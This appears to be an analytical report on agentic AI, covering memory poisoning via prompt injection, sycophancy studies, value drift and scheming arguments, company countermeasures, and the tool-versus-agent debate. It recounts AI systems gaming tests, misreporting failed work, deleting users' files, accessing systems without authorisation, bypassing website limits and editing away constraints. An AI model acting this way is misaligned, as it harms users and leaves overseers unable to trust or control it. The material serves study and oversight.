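Paying customers may also give up a property because it has caused them trouble. Persistent memory, self-editing and long-running autonomy each add a kind of failure that a plain chatbot doesn't have. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed a series of incidents, and their responses show how companies react when their agents do harm. Strict continual learning has had little chance to cause harm because the leading developers don't sell it.

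### False and planted memories

An assistant with memory can save its mistakes about a user, while a chatbot without memory loses them when the session ends. If the bookkeeper remarks that the firm might start paying one supplier after 60 days, the invoice assistant might save this as a decision, in a note that looks just like the correct ones around it. The harness would then load the note every morning, and the assistant would pay that supplier late every month.

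An outsider can cause the same damage on purpose through prompt injection, which is text planted in a web page, file or message that an agent mistakes for an instruction. In an agent without memory, the effect usually ends with the session. But if the agent saves a note based on the planted text, the note can affect its behavior weeks later, in sessions when it reads nothing suspicious. An investigator might have to trace a strange payment in June back to an email from March.

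A harness can label each note with its source and ask the user before saving anything that came from outside. This helps, but the invoice assistant's job is to read what outsiders send, so many of its notes, such as a supplier's new address, would need approval. A bookkeeper who has to approve them all may soon stop reading them.

Assistants can also confirm memories they never stored. *OP-Bench* (2026), a set of tests for assistants with memory, generates plausible but false versions of a user's memories, then asks questions that assume they are true. For example, the bookkeeper might write "as I told you, this supplier gives us 5% off" when the assistant's notes mention no discount. The assistant should reply that it has no record of one. If it agrees instead, OP-Bench counts this as a form of sycophancy, language models' tendency to put agreeing with the user ahead of accuracy.

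### Does memory make an assistant more flattering?

Several experiments suggest that memory makes sycophancy worse. *Recalling Too Well* (2026) compared models that used a memory system with models that read the earlier conversations in full. Across three memory systems, five models and five types of chat history, the memory systems led to more sycophancy. Much of the increase came from the extraction step, in which the system picks what to save.

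One likely reason is that extraction drops the context of a remark. Suppose the bookkeeper says that a purchase is free of sales tax, the assistant explains why it isn't, and the bookkeeper accepts this. The correction is in the full conversation but not in a note that reads "user believes this purchase is tax-free", so an assistant that relies on the note may go along with the mistake.

*Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (2026) found more mixed results. It compared nine models' personalised and ordinary replies to two sets of questions. One set came from an online forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong, and the other contained open-ended requests for personal advice. On the paper's scale, a score of about 50% means personalisation made no difference.

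- For emotional validation, the average was 63.8% on the disputes and 65.8% on the advice questions. The increase was statistically significant in seven of the nine models on the disputes and in six on the advice questions.
- For acceptance of the user's framing of the problem, the average was 50.9% on the disputes and only 26.8% on the advice questions.

Personalised replies were warmer but no more likely to accept the user's version of events, and on the advice questions they were much less likely to accept it. This doesn't contradict the results on memory systems, because those tests measured how far a model moved away from a correct answer, and a personal dispute often doesn't have one.

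The effect also depends on the model. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) found that models generally agreed with users more when they had stored user profiles, but Llama 4 Scout did not, possibly because it was poor at building them. Information about the user did not increase sycophancy in GPT 5.1, so developers can probably avoid much of the problem.

It is less clear whether an assistant flatters people because it knows them or because any personal description has this effect. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) describes a test in which a model gets the same question with no profile, with the user's own profile, and with the profile of someone as different from the user as possible. If both profiles increase agreement equally, more accurate profiles won't solve the problem.

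Companies that sell memory have published little about any of this, and OpenAI's three tests of ChatGPT's memory don't measure flattery.

### An agent that keeps its conclusions

The invoice assistant's behaviour can change after the firm has tested it, because the assistant can write rules for itself, such as the one about documents marked "copy".

Herd (2025), in *LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment*, argues that this will happen to an agent's values as well as its habits. By alignment, Herd means roughly how well a system's goals and behaviour match what people want from it. The argument has four steps:

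1. Agents will have memory, because an agent without it is like a worker with severe amnesia. Such a worker can follow written instructions but never learns the common errors in a job.
2. Some of what an agent remembers will be its own conclusions. Most will be mundane, such as which folder a report belongs in.
3. A new belief can change what an agent does even if its goals stay the same. An agent that aims to be helpful and harmless to people might conclude that "people" includes some animals or AIs. It would then apply the same goal very differently.
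4. Developers can't easily block such conclusions, because they come from the same kind of learning that makes the agent useful.

Herd compares this to a child who learns that meat comes from killing animals and becomes a vegetarian. The child may have cared about animals all along. Herd also thinks an agent that reflects on its beliefs could settle into a stable set of values, but that nobody can yet predict whether this would turn out well or badly.

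The weakest part of the argument is the evidence. Herd mentions chats in which a model claimed to be self-aware and to want to survive, but admits not having studied these reports closely or reproduced them. Herd wants researchers to test the idea by giving simple agents memory in text-based virtual worlds.

When Herd published the argument in April 2025, agents weren't yet competent enough to direct their own learning, and Herd knew of none with the kind of memory that caused concern. That has changed now that OpenClaw and Hermes write and revise their own skills by default, although most of what they save is probably harmless, such as which folder reports go in.

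Redwood Research's *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values* builds on Herd's argument. It considers an AI that, when first released, only occasionally schemes, meaning that it secretly works against its developers. If its long-term memory keeps the reasoning from those occasions, it could start to scheme consistently. Redwood Research, which studies how to use untrustworthy AI safely, thinks some countermeasures would take fairly little effort.

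The main reply to Herd is that people can read and correct written memories. A commenter on the post noted that ChatGPT's users can edit, clear or disable its memory, though the AI does most of the writing. Another advantage of text over changed weights is that evaluators can load an agent's notes into the same frozen model and repeat the original safety tests. They could then delete half of the notes and test again to see which ones matter.

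This reply is convincing for a short list of facts, but less so for a folder of several hundred notes that nobody opens. A reader may also fail to recognise the note that matters. Anyone can see that "pay this supplier twice" is wrong, but "LLM agents are a type of person", one of Herd's examples, looks like a philosophical opinion, and its effects would depend on what the agent did with it. Reading the notes therefore can't replace testing the agent that uses them. Companies could run such tests on agents with a year of notes, but it isn't clear that any do so routinely.

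### Small errors in long runs

Long-running autonomy gives mistakes time to build up, so its reliability depends heavily on whether they are caught along the way. Suppose an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, and any uncorrected mistake ruins the result. A job of *n* steps then has a 0.99^*n* chance of coming out right, which is 67% for 40 steps and 13% for 200. If automatic checks catch and correct nine out of ten mistakes, the chance for 200 steps rises to 82%.

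In *The Secret To Long-Horizon Agent Autonomy?*, Gorman (2026), who trains software developers, looks into claims that coding agents built complex software over hours or days without help. Gorman found that the agents that really had worked alone hadn't done the work reliably. An agent may delete a failing test, or write code that returns the expected answer without calculating it, and then report success. Later parts of the job build on the broken part. Gorman calls this "silent failing".

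Gorman prefers mutation testing, in which a programmer adds faults to the code to see whether its tests fail. If they don't, passing them is little evidence that the code works. Gorman gives no failure rates, but METR had a related problem when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. After METR discarded the model's attempts to cheat, it had no data left for several long tasks. It estimated the model's time horizon at 71 hours, with a range from 13 to 11,400 hours, but didn't consider the figure reliable.

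Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found a clear case of silent failure when it tested models on its own work. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models tasks that Epoch's staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research, and graded the results by the standards that apply to employees. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models but set their token limit too low, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about what the models could do, and a reader who saw only the final report could easily have believed it.

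A score of 100% on these tasks would mean that Epoch could hand the work over to a model. In October the two best models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, averaged 65%. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports a repeat of the test in November with six models, none of which met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra also averaged 65%. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher, although the two models roughly tie on Epoch's index of general benchmarks. The models tended to settle for their first attempt and preferred their own output to better work by people, which is a bad sign for long runs in which an agent checks its own work.

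These are demanding tasks at a single organisation, and Epoch has already removed one from the test because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try. Agents have also improved rapidly on the Remote Labor Index, which measures how often human judges consider an agent's work on a freelance project at least as good as a paid professional's. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best result rose from 2.5% when the index was launched to 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, which still fell short on about five projects in six.

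Gorman's further claim that nobody has shown reliable long-running autonomy anywhere now looks too strong. Linford (2026), in *Anthropic opens Fable 5.2 as checkable proof reshapes trust*, reports that Anthropic's new model built a machine-checkable proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. A proof checker rejects any invalid step, so errors can't build up unseen. Most office work has no comparable check to catch, for example, an email sent to the wrong supplier.

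### The incidents of 2026

Some failures that companies disclosed in 2026 were much more serious than a misleading report. In July, OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026) recorded that GPT-5.6 Sol had deleted users' files and entire working databases without consent. OpenAI had warned of such risks beforehand. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published on July 9, called the launch's safeguards "our most robust yet", but its introduction focuses on dangerous capabilities in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. Safeguards against those capabilities wouldn't necessarily stop an agent from deleting its user's files.

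On July 30, Anthropic disclosed that several of its models, including Claude Mythos 5 and an internal research model, had gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity tests. According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet.

Anthropic later concluded that Claude had kept to the exercises it was given, had sometimes tried to stop the task, and had never tried to hide what it did. A more worrying result came from a follow-up test, in which researchers edited one transcript to make it clearer that the model was not in a simulation. Mythos 5 still took offensive actions, even though it acknowledged a greater chance of real harm.

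In September, OpenAI published reports on six more incidents, its first under a new disclosure framework. The incidents included models hiding mistakes and breaking rules (Abdullahi, 2026, *OpenAI Reveals 6 AI Misalignment Incidents*). In one, an agent removed an "obligation to be subservient" (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*). That sounds like self-editing.

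On October 16, OpenAI disclosed four more incidents, involving financial, medical and government data. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, noted that OpenAI rated two of them critical but did not discover or disclose them until months later. OpenAI had published 19 cases by then, most from May or June.

According to Southern (2026), in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, Anthropic's October report described Claude submitting real forms and working around restrictions on real websites, both in tests and in internal use. Anthropic called the impact minimal.

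Anthropic had earlier argued that the behaviour in its cybersecurity incidents was unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody instructs Claude to carry out an attack. That argument is reasonable for attacks but less reassuring about agents in general, because GPT-5.6 Sol deleted real customers' data and Claude got around website restrictions outside cybersecurity exercises too.

Most of these incidents seem to have come from giving an agent tools and letting it act without a person watching each step. Memory had no obvious part in them, but it could still be unsafe, because bad decisions that a flattering assistant encouraged are much harder for a company to count than deleted databases.

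### What the companies changed

In October, Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations, which was its strongest response. It had taken smaller steps by the end of August. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes an automatic check that looks for attempts to escape a test environment, blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

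Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's new monitoring is meant to alert safety and security staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity, and to pause the model automatically if they can't resolve the alert in that time. An agent that makes a tool call every ten seconds could make 180 of them in half an hour. That delay is far too long if the agent is deleting files, though it may be acceptable if the agent is reading them.

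Anthropic also cut off most outbound internet traffic from its systems and, from April, temporarily moved about 150 product engineers to security work. Each team could return once it had met certain security criteria. Both companies slowed or paused some training and releases, but "neither is stopping", according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026).

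Not every step back followed an incident, and some didn't last:

| Step | Did it remove a property or fence it? | Did it last? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic suspends live internet access in internal evaluations | Removed a tool, but only in its own tests | Apparently still in force in early December |
| Anthropic blocks attempts to escape test environments | Fenced long-running autonomy in tests | Apparently yes |
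| OpenAI adds alerts and automatic pauses | Fenced long-running autonomy | Apparently yes |
| Both companies pause some training and releases | Delayed new models | No. Both released major models in the autumn. |
| Anthropic limits Claude Mythos 5.2 to vetted groups | Fenced one model by choosing its users | Yes so far. Fable 5.2, its more restricted twin, is on all paid plans. |
| Anthropic turns Claude's memory off by default for businesses | Removed memory from the default, but kept it on offer | Yes so far |
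| OpenClaw requires approval for new skills | Fenced self-editing | No. It dropped the requirement within months and later let users undo changes. |

The change to business memory is the closest to a retreat, but it came with the August redesign, and Anthropic hasn't linked it to any harm. Administrators may simply have wanted more control over employees' data.

For most customers, agents became more independent while the disclosures were coming out. Claude Code's auto mode became the default on August 14, about two weeks after Anthropic's first disclosure. In September, OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, promoting it for filling in online forms, updating customer records and installing software. OpenAI announced its always-on dots less than two weeks after disclosing the six incidents. Claude Duet followed on October 21, twelve days after Anthropic reported that Claude had been working around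 website restrictions.

Some of these launches included their own safeguards. Dots need approval for purchases, and in Anthropic's experiment, auto mode blocked far more dangerous commands than human testers did. A company could reasonably argue that adding such checks is a better response than withdrawing the product, especially when the original incident came from a badly set up test. The argument is weaker for incidents that took months to find, because a safeguard is only useful if somebody notices when an agent gets past it.

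So far, the companies have mostly imposed the strictest limits on their own tests, where the limits cost them little revenue. Outside pressure may eventually lead to larger changes. California sued OpenAI in November over 80 loss-of-control incidents, according to a headline in *Patching AI-found flaws becomes the new bottleneck* (Linford, 2026).

Anthropic's suspension of internet access in tests protects outsiders from its experiments, but customers' agents still use the live web. Tests on a closed copy of the web may miss the behaviour that caused the trouble in October, such as getting around a real site's restrictions.

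## Who argues that agentic AI can be avoided, and does the record bear them out?

After the incidents of 2026, companies put new limits on their agents but kept selling them. For well over a decade, some researchers have argued that very capable AI is possible without agents. Others reply that tools will keep turning into agents, whatever their makers intend. The spread of the four properties gives some evidence about who was right.

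### Three meanings of "avoidable"

Suppose the firm buys a system that reads invoices and prints a list of payments for the bookkeeper to make. Someone who says that agentic AI is avoidable could mean three different things:

- The technical claim is that a system can be very capable without being an agent.
- The economic claim is that such a system can hold its own against rivals that also make the payments.
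- The political claim is that a society could choose to do without agents even if they sold better.

A person can accept one of these claims and reject the others. Products on sale are evidence mainly about the economic claim and, to a lesser extent, the technical one. The political claim depends on laws and agreements.

### Karnofsky's tool AI

In 2012, Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, published a critique of the Singularity Institute (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI), a research group that worried about superintelligent AI. *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2* reproduces one of his objections, that the institute neglected the difference between a tool and an agent.

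His example was Google Maps, which scores several routes by distance and likely traffic and shows the best one. A driver who dislikes that route can change the settings or ignore it. Karnofsky described the difference as a choice about the last step of a program:

1. Calculate which action would maximise some quantity, given the data.
2. Either show the user a summary of the calculation (a tool) or carry out the action (an agent).

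He argued that programmers can choose the tool version wherever they can separate these steps, and that this version has no reason to deceive anyone. He thought people should picture even very advanced AI this way by default.

Today's agents keep the two steps separate. The model requests a tool call, and the harness carries it out. A harness that shows each request to the user and waits for approval is close to Karnofsky's tool mode, which supports his technical point. But this separation also makes it very easy to turn a tool into an agent. Anthropic made auto mode the default in Claude Code by changing a setting, without needing a new kind of model.

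Karnofsky's confidence about deception has held up less well. Cursor's Tab is a tool in his sense, since it suggests edits that the programmer can ignore, but its training rewards suggestions that people accept. For Tab, this mostly meant fewer bad suggestions. In a system that gives advice about a business or a marriage, the same kind of training could favour telling people what they like to hear.

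### Drexler's Comprehensive AI Services

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) proposed a model called Comprehensive AI Services, in which general intelligence belongs to a large collection of services, including services that develop new ones. If somebody wants AI to design spacecraft, the development services build and test a spacecraft-design service, much as engineers would. The collection improves as AI automates more of AI research, so it doesn't need an agent that rewrites itself.

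Drexler expects there to be agents, and called them "useful products" in a 2018 talk at EA Global, a conference on effective altruism. But he considers a single general agent that modifies itself and pursues open-ended goals unnecessary. In his view, economic and military competition rewards services that are good, reliable and cheap, and such an agent would add little.

But he thinks someone will probably build one "unless actively prevented", because many people want to. He also sees no clear line between safe services and dangerous agents. In a later post, quoted in *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents*, he wrote that the importance of concerns about agents is "assumed, not debated".

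Drexler also made a testable prediction that developers would pool the experience of many agents and train them centrally, because agents that learned only from their own experience couldn't keep up. Suppose 10,000 firms each receive five credit notes a year. An assistant that learns alone has five examples a year, while a central developer has 50,000 and can spread the cost of training over all the firms. The developer can also test each new version before releasing it. Drexler's own example was Tesla, which was then producing about 100,000 cars a year with self-driving hardware and collecting driving experience from all of them.

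### Bengio's Scientist AI

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) describe three "pillars" of agency: intelligence (the ability to acquire and use knowledge), affordances (the actions open to a system) and goal-directedness (a preference for some outcomes over others). They argue that an AI needs all three to pose the danger they fear, so removing one would prevent most loss of control. Their proposed Scientist AI would keep its intelligence but have no goals and very few affordances.

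The proposed system would combine a world model, which would generate theories to explain the available data, with an inference machine, which would use those theories to answer questions with probabilities. For example, a bookkeeper might ask whether a supplier had overcharged the firm on purpose, and the system might answer 4%. Training would aim at a single correct probability for each question, so the system could not choose an answer based on how that answer would affect the world.

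Some predictions affect what they predict, such as an election forecast that changes how people vote. For these, a user could ask how likely the outcome would be if nobody saw the prediction.

Scientist AI's design also excludes persistent memory. Bengio and colleagues argue that a system needs some lasting state to keep track of a goal, so theirs would start afresh with every question. It would give the same answer to two identical questions, whatever anyone had asked in between.

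Scientist AI could help human scientists and support research on safer AI. It could also act as a guardrail that estimates the chance that an agent's next action would cause harm and blocks the action if that chance is above a threshold. If the threshold is 1% and the guardrail's estimate is 0.6%, but the true chance could be as high as 1.5%, a cautious guardrail would use the higher figure and block the action. Bengio and colleagues add that the guardrail must be at least as capable as the agent it checks, or the agent may find a way around it.

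The guardrail is the part of the Scientist AI proposal that most resembles something on the market. Claude Code's auto mode isn't a Scientist AI, but it also checks each action before it runs. Anthropic uses this check to let its agent work with fewer interruptions, so this kind of safeguard can help agents spread, even if those who proposed the guardrail would have preferred fewer agents.

Bengio and colleagues are confident that non-agentic AI could provide many of the benefits of AI. They are more cautious about the economics, and expect competition between companies and countries to favor more agentic systems.

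### Mitchell's limit on autonomy

Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, draw a line further along. They accept semi-autonomous agents and object to systems that can write and run their own code "beyond predefined constraints". Their scale has five levels:

1. The model's output has no effect on what the program does next.
2. The model chooses between paths that a programmer has written.
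3. The model chooses which tool to call and with what inputs.
4. The model decides whether to continue and what to do next.
5. The model writes new code and runs it.

They argue that people face more risk as they hand over more control. A model that gets a fact wrong at level 3 may call the wrong tool. At level 4 the mistake can cause more mistakes, and at level 5 nothing in the program limits its effects. They also acknowledge that an agent that needs less guidance can help more.

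This is an argument about what developers should do, so the spread of agents doesn't refute it. But the line is hard to apply. Codex and Claude Code write and run new code, which puts them at level 5 of the scale, yet they usually do so within permissions that someone else has set, so they may not count as fully autonomous under the written definition. An OpenClaw agent that repairs its own program comes closer, although in the published example a person still reviews each repair.

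### Barak's forklift

The computer scientist Boaz Barak separates intelligence from agency in a different way. In *GPT as an “Intelligence Forklift”*, Barak (2023) compares a language model to a forklift, which has no goals but lets its driver lift more than a champion weightlifter can. Similarly, a model that has learned to predict text can supply intelligence to a person or to an agent built on top of it.

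Barak estimated that 99.9% of the computing behind a system such as GPT-3.5 went into the predictor, and that turning it into a chatbot took only a light "adapter". Training a predictor requires a vast number of small adjustments, and a model couldn't make that many if it had to act and wait for a reward each time. He thinks that if many agents get their intelligence from the same predictor, we are more likely to see many competing agents than a single dominant one, though he adds that this might not be safer.

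Barak's figure, with 99.9% of computing spent on the predictor and 0.1% on the adapter, no longer describes some of the agents on sale. Cursor built Composer 2.5 on Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Creeta, in *Composer 2.5 hits near-frontier at 60 lower spend*, reports that about 85% of the total computing went into Cursor's own additional training, leaving about 15% for the original model. Digital Applied reports a similar reversal for Composer 1.5.

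These are second-hand accounts of Cursor's figures, and the 85% may include further training on predicting code as well as reinforcement learning. But OpenAI's models suggest the same trend. According to the research firm SemiAnalysis, o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series all used GPT-4o as their base, so for 18 months OpenAI's gains came from later training alone. It is less clear how much ability reinforcement learning adds for a given amount of computing, and Epoch AI considers the data thin.

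Rush explains in *A technical report on Composer 2* that the model did better after reinforcement learning if it had first improved at prediction. Barak therefore seems right that agents depend heavily on a predictor, though the adapter is no longer light.

The five views make quite different claims:

| | Can AI be powerful without being an agent? | Can it compete with agents? |
|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky | Yes, if programmers can separate planning from acting | Expected tools to be the normal form of AI |
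| Drexler | Yes, as a collection of services, some of them limited agents | Yes, against general agents that modify themselves |
| Bengio and colleagues | Yes, without goals and with few ways to act | For many uses, though competition favours agents |
| Mitchell and colleagues | Not their question | Limited agents offer a better balance of benefit and risk |
| Barak | Largely, because the predictor supplies most of the intelligence | Doesn't claim that it can |

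### Gwern's two arguments for agents

Gwern, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, disputes both the economic claim and the technical one.

The economic argument for agentic AI is that people want results and settle for advice. A driver who asks Google Maps for directions wants to get somewhere. Having a person carry out or approve each step also slows the process down. By Amdahl's law, if the person accounts for a share *h* of the total time, speeding up everything else can make the whole process at most 1/*h* times as fast.

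This limit can be severe in Claude Code, where the median turn lasted about 45 seconds. If the programmer then takes three minutes to read the result and write the next request, those three minutes make up 80% of the cycle, and even an infinitely fast agent would make the work only 1.25 times as fast. Letting the agent continue without the programmer could save far more time.

Gwern adds that people get worse at checking AI as it improves. In "advanced chess", where people play with computer help, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the computer to catch blunders. Later, players mainly chose between moves suggested by several programs. By about 2007, Gwern writes, human errors increasingly decided games, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square.

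Gwern argues on technical grounds that agents also learn and think better, because they can choose their own data and how much computing to use on a problem. Suppose a firm requires a manager's signature on invoices above an unwritten limit between £0 and £1,000. A system that learns from random old invoices needs roughly 100 to find the limit to within £10. A system that can choose which amounts to ask about starts with £500, then tries £250 or £750, and needs only seven questions, because seven halvings divide the range into 128 parts. In the best cases, choosing the data cuts the number of examples needed for an error of ε from around 1/ε to around log(1/ε).

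Gwern cites AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, as a real example. It reached professional level by predicting the moves in human games, and became superhuman only after playing against itself.

Gwern also offers a short proof that the best agent must be at least as good as the best tool, since an agent can always choose to do nothing except answer. The proof assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help. It also compares only performance, so an agent that does slightly better work would count as better even if it occasionally deleted a database.

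The technical argument relies on a very broad idea of agency. Gwern counts almost any choice inside a program, even which words in a sentence a network gives the most weight. By that standard, ChatGPT already had plenty of agency in 2022, when it could only answer. Most of the gains from choosing data also come during training, so a developer could train a model by trial and error and then sell it as a chatbot without tools. The argument explains why developers train models through action, but not why a firm's invoice assistant has to make payments itself.

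### MIRI's argument from training

MIRI, the institute that Karnofsky criticised, has an argument that would fill this gap. The website for its leaders' book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that AIs become more driven as developers train them to be more effective. If so, a model that has learned to succeed at hard tasks may stay driven when someone deploys it as a chatbot.

One of the website's examples is Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which sometimes passed programming tests by hard-coding the expected answers or changing the tests. Users reported that it also hid some of these shortcuts in other files. Neither the users nor Anthropic had asked for this. The website also argues that longer tasks require more initiative, so developers who train models for longer tasks will get models that take more initiative.

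The cheating shows that training can produce a habit of passing tests by whatever method works, but not that a model has a goal that lasts beyond the task. Developers can correct some of these habits once they notice them, as Cursor did when Composer learned to avoid penalties.

Bengio and colleagues agree with much of this diagnosis. They describe a model that only predicts human text as having no goals, and say developers usually add goal-directedness later, partly through reinforcement learning. They disagree with MIRI mainly about whether another kind of training could produce an equally capable system. SemiAnalysis's account suggests this would be difficult, because a developer that refused to use reinforcement learning would have missed the improvements OpenAI made in those 18 months. But nobody appears to have trained a Scientist AI on a similar scale, so the two approaches haven't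 been fairly compared.

### Armstrong's self-recommending tool

In *Tools want to become agents*, AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong argues that a tool could become an agent by giving good advice. He imagines asking a tool for the best plan to reach a goal with the resources available, which include the tool itself. If a bookkeeper asks for the cheapest way to keep the supplier accounts correct all year, the best plan may be to connect the tool to the mailbox and the bank and let it do the work. The smarter the tool, the better this plan becomes. The plan might also be so complicated that nobody notices that it lets the tool act on its own.

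A commenter on Armstrong's post objected that a tool told to do a job and stop would stop, just as Google Maps doesn't give directions to Timbuktu when asked for the way to Tunbridge Wells. Armstrong replied that a tool could stop after suggesting a plan, but the plan could still be to turn the tool into an agent.

Armstrong's reply is logically sound, but people still have to accept the plan, and nothing suggests that agents spread because chatbots recommended them. OpenAI and Anthropic had ordinary business reasons to add tools and memory.

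Another reader of the post asked how anyone could stop people from making a tool more agentic when each small change "seems like a good idea at the time". This describes ChatGPT's history quite well. Over about three and a half years, OpenAI added tools, then memory, scheduled tasks and always-on dots. Each addition was useful on its own, and several were optional at launch.

### Which view predicted the spread of memory?

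An outcome supports one view over another only if the first view made it more likely. Suppose, for illustration, that memory had a 90% chance of becoming the default in the main chatbots if Gwern's view was right, and a 60% chance if Karnofsky's was. Someone who had thought the two views equally likely should then, after seeing memory become the default, raise the probability of Gwern's only from 50% to 60%, since 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.6) = 0.6.

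Gwern listed long-term memory among the resources that agents would learn to use, but memory also improves tools. A map app is better if it remembers where its user lives, and Karnofsky would have had no reason to expect people to refuse such an app.

The spread of memory is a bigger problem for Scientist AI, because Bengio and colleagues consider a lasting state necessary for pursuing goals. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini now carry information from one conversation to the next for most personal accounts, so developers haven't voluntarily settled on systems that start each conversation afresh.

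Memory isn't sufficient, though. A chatbot that remembers a nut allergy still has no goals of its own and does nothing until somebody types. Memory gets closer to what worries them when it is combined with long-running autonomy. For example, a dot can keep track of a search for a flat and check the listings while its owner is asleep, although even then the owner chose the goal.

### The rarity of continual learning

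Drexler was most accurate about continual learning. He expected centralised training on pooled experience to prevail, and the weights of the leading general-purpose assistants don't change during use. Cursor's rapid retraining is very close to what he described. Some of his reasons, such as easier testing and lower cost, were also right.

Gwern's view gives less reason to expect continual learning to be rare, since one might expect agents that gain so much from acting and learning to keep learning after deployment. But its rarity is only weak evidence against the argument, because Gwern wrote mostly about training, where learning through action has become common.

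Drexler's prediction that learning would be centralized has held for model weights, but this doesn't show that agents are avoidable. Composer learns centrally and is still an agent, and the pooled data makes it a better one. The prediction has not held for the text that agents write for their own later use. An agent that writes a rule about credit notes after a mistake at one firm has learned individually, without anyone else's data and with less compute than training would take.

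### Self-editing and the automation of research

Drexler saw no compelling practical reason to build general agents that modify themselves. OpenClaw and Hermes now let their agents write and change skills by default, but this is much more modest than the self-modification he had in mind, because the agents change readable instructions and not the underlying model.

Research on self-editing also partly supports him. The Darwin Gödel Machine's gains could have come from testing many versions and keeping the good ones, without much insight behind each edit. That would be closer to a development process than to an agent that understands how to improve itself.

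Anthropic's use of Claude to build later models also fits Drexler's account, because AI does more of the research while engineers direct it and test the product. But Drexler expected the systems that develop AI to be separate from the ones that companies sell, and Anthropic uses Claude for both. Gwern also predicted that AI would help design AI, so this development is little evidence for one view over the other.

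OpenClaw's policy on approval is better evidence for Gwern's economic argument. Its developers soon dropped the rule that a person must approve every new skill, although nobody had yet shown that the agents' skills were reliable. The approval step was a burden on users, as Gwern's argument would suggest.

### Do short turns count against Gwern?

The median turn in Claude Code barely changed in length over several months, and most of the business agents that Pan and colleagues studied made only short runs. If agents had as large an advantage as Gwern expects, the typical run should have become longer as models improved. These findings are more likely if people prefer to keep AI under close control.

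Short turns show that people often give agents small jobs, many of which may never have needed more time. They are not evidence that people prefer tools, because Claude Code can edit several files and run the tests in 45 seconds. Karnofsky's tool would have shown the edits and left the programmer to make them.

Gwern also made an exception for agents that are "considerably worse" than tools, and unreliability is the main reason business teams gave for limiting their agents. Where developers consider agents reliable enough, they have begun to remove the person who checks the agents' actions. In Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands, human review had become a weaker check than auto mode, much as in advanced chess.

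Gwern's economic argument is hard to test because it fits almost any result. Its supporters can take fast adoption as evidence of the pressure to use agents, and blame slow adoption on regulation or fear of disaster. A fairer test would be whether people keep choosing tools over agents for years in work where agents are cheap, legal and reliable. Always-on assistants have been on sale only since September 2026, so it is too early to tell.

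### What sales can't settle

The popularity of agents doesn't show that the alternatives were impossible, because customers can choose only between products that exist, and no leading developer appears to sell a Scientist AI. Companies have put far more money and effort into agents, so any comparison today would be between a mature product and a research plan. If one company had spent as much on a system that gives calibrated answers as others spent on coding agents, it might have found many buyers among scientists, doctors and insurers.

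Tools are also still widely used. Very many programmers use Cursor's Tab, and ChatGPT has an enormous number of free users who can't get a dot. The weak version of the economic claim, that tools can keep a large market alongside agents, is true so far. There is much less support for the stronger version, that a company could sell only tools and keep up with its rivals. The same models usually power both tools and agents, and developers increasingly train these models to act.

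### A predictor with a harness

Bengio and colleagues describe how a user could turn even a perfect Scientist AI into an agent. A program repeatedly asks the system what an agent would do next to reach some goal, carries out the answer, and includes the result in the next question.

At our firm, the program might send the predictor the question, "What would a competent bookkeeper do now?" The most likely answer is to open the first invoice. The program would then open it, add its text to the question and send the question again. After forty rounds there would be ten draft payments at the bank, just as with the original assistant. The whole system would have pursued a goal from start to finish, even though the predictor had only answered forty separate questions, without any goal or memory.

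Bengio and colleagues propose using a second copy of Scientist AI to block questions that could lead to harm. This should work for a request to design a weapon. Catching a series of forty ordinary questions would be harder, because none of them looks dangerous alone. A company that runs the system on its own servers could look for users who ask thousands of connected questions and cut them off. If it published the weights, anyone with a powerful enough computer could run the model and add a harness, and the company could not stop them.

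People can therefore use a model as an agent even if it was built to be non-agentic. Bengio and colleagues accept this, and say technical safeguards won't be enough without laws and international treaties.

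## Could laws or agreements keep these properties optional?

Laws and treaties matter because a company that leaves a property out may lose customers to one that includes it. Suppose companies A and B sell similar agents, and each is deciding whether to let its agent work overnight without approval. The table shows what each would earn in a year, in billions of pounds.

| | B holds back | B goes further |
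|---|---|---|
| A holds back | A earns 6, B earns 6 | A earns 2, B earns 8 |
| A goes further | A earns 8, B earns 2 | A earns 4, B earns 4 |

A earns more by going further, whatever B does. It earns 8 instead of 6 if B holds back, and 4 instead of 2 if B also goes further. B faces the same choice, so both go further and earn 4 each, although they would have earned 6 each by holding back. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. The shared loss could come from price cuts, or from accidents that make customers distrust every agent.

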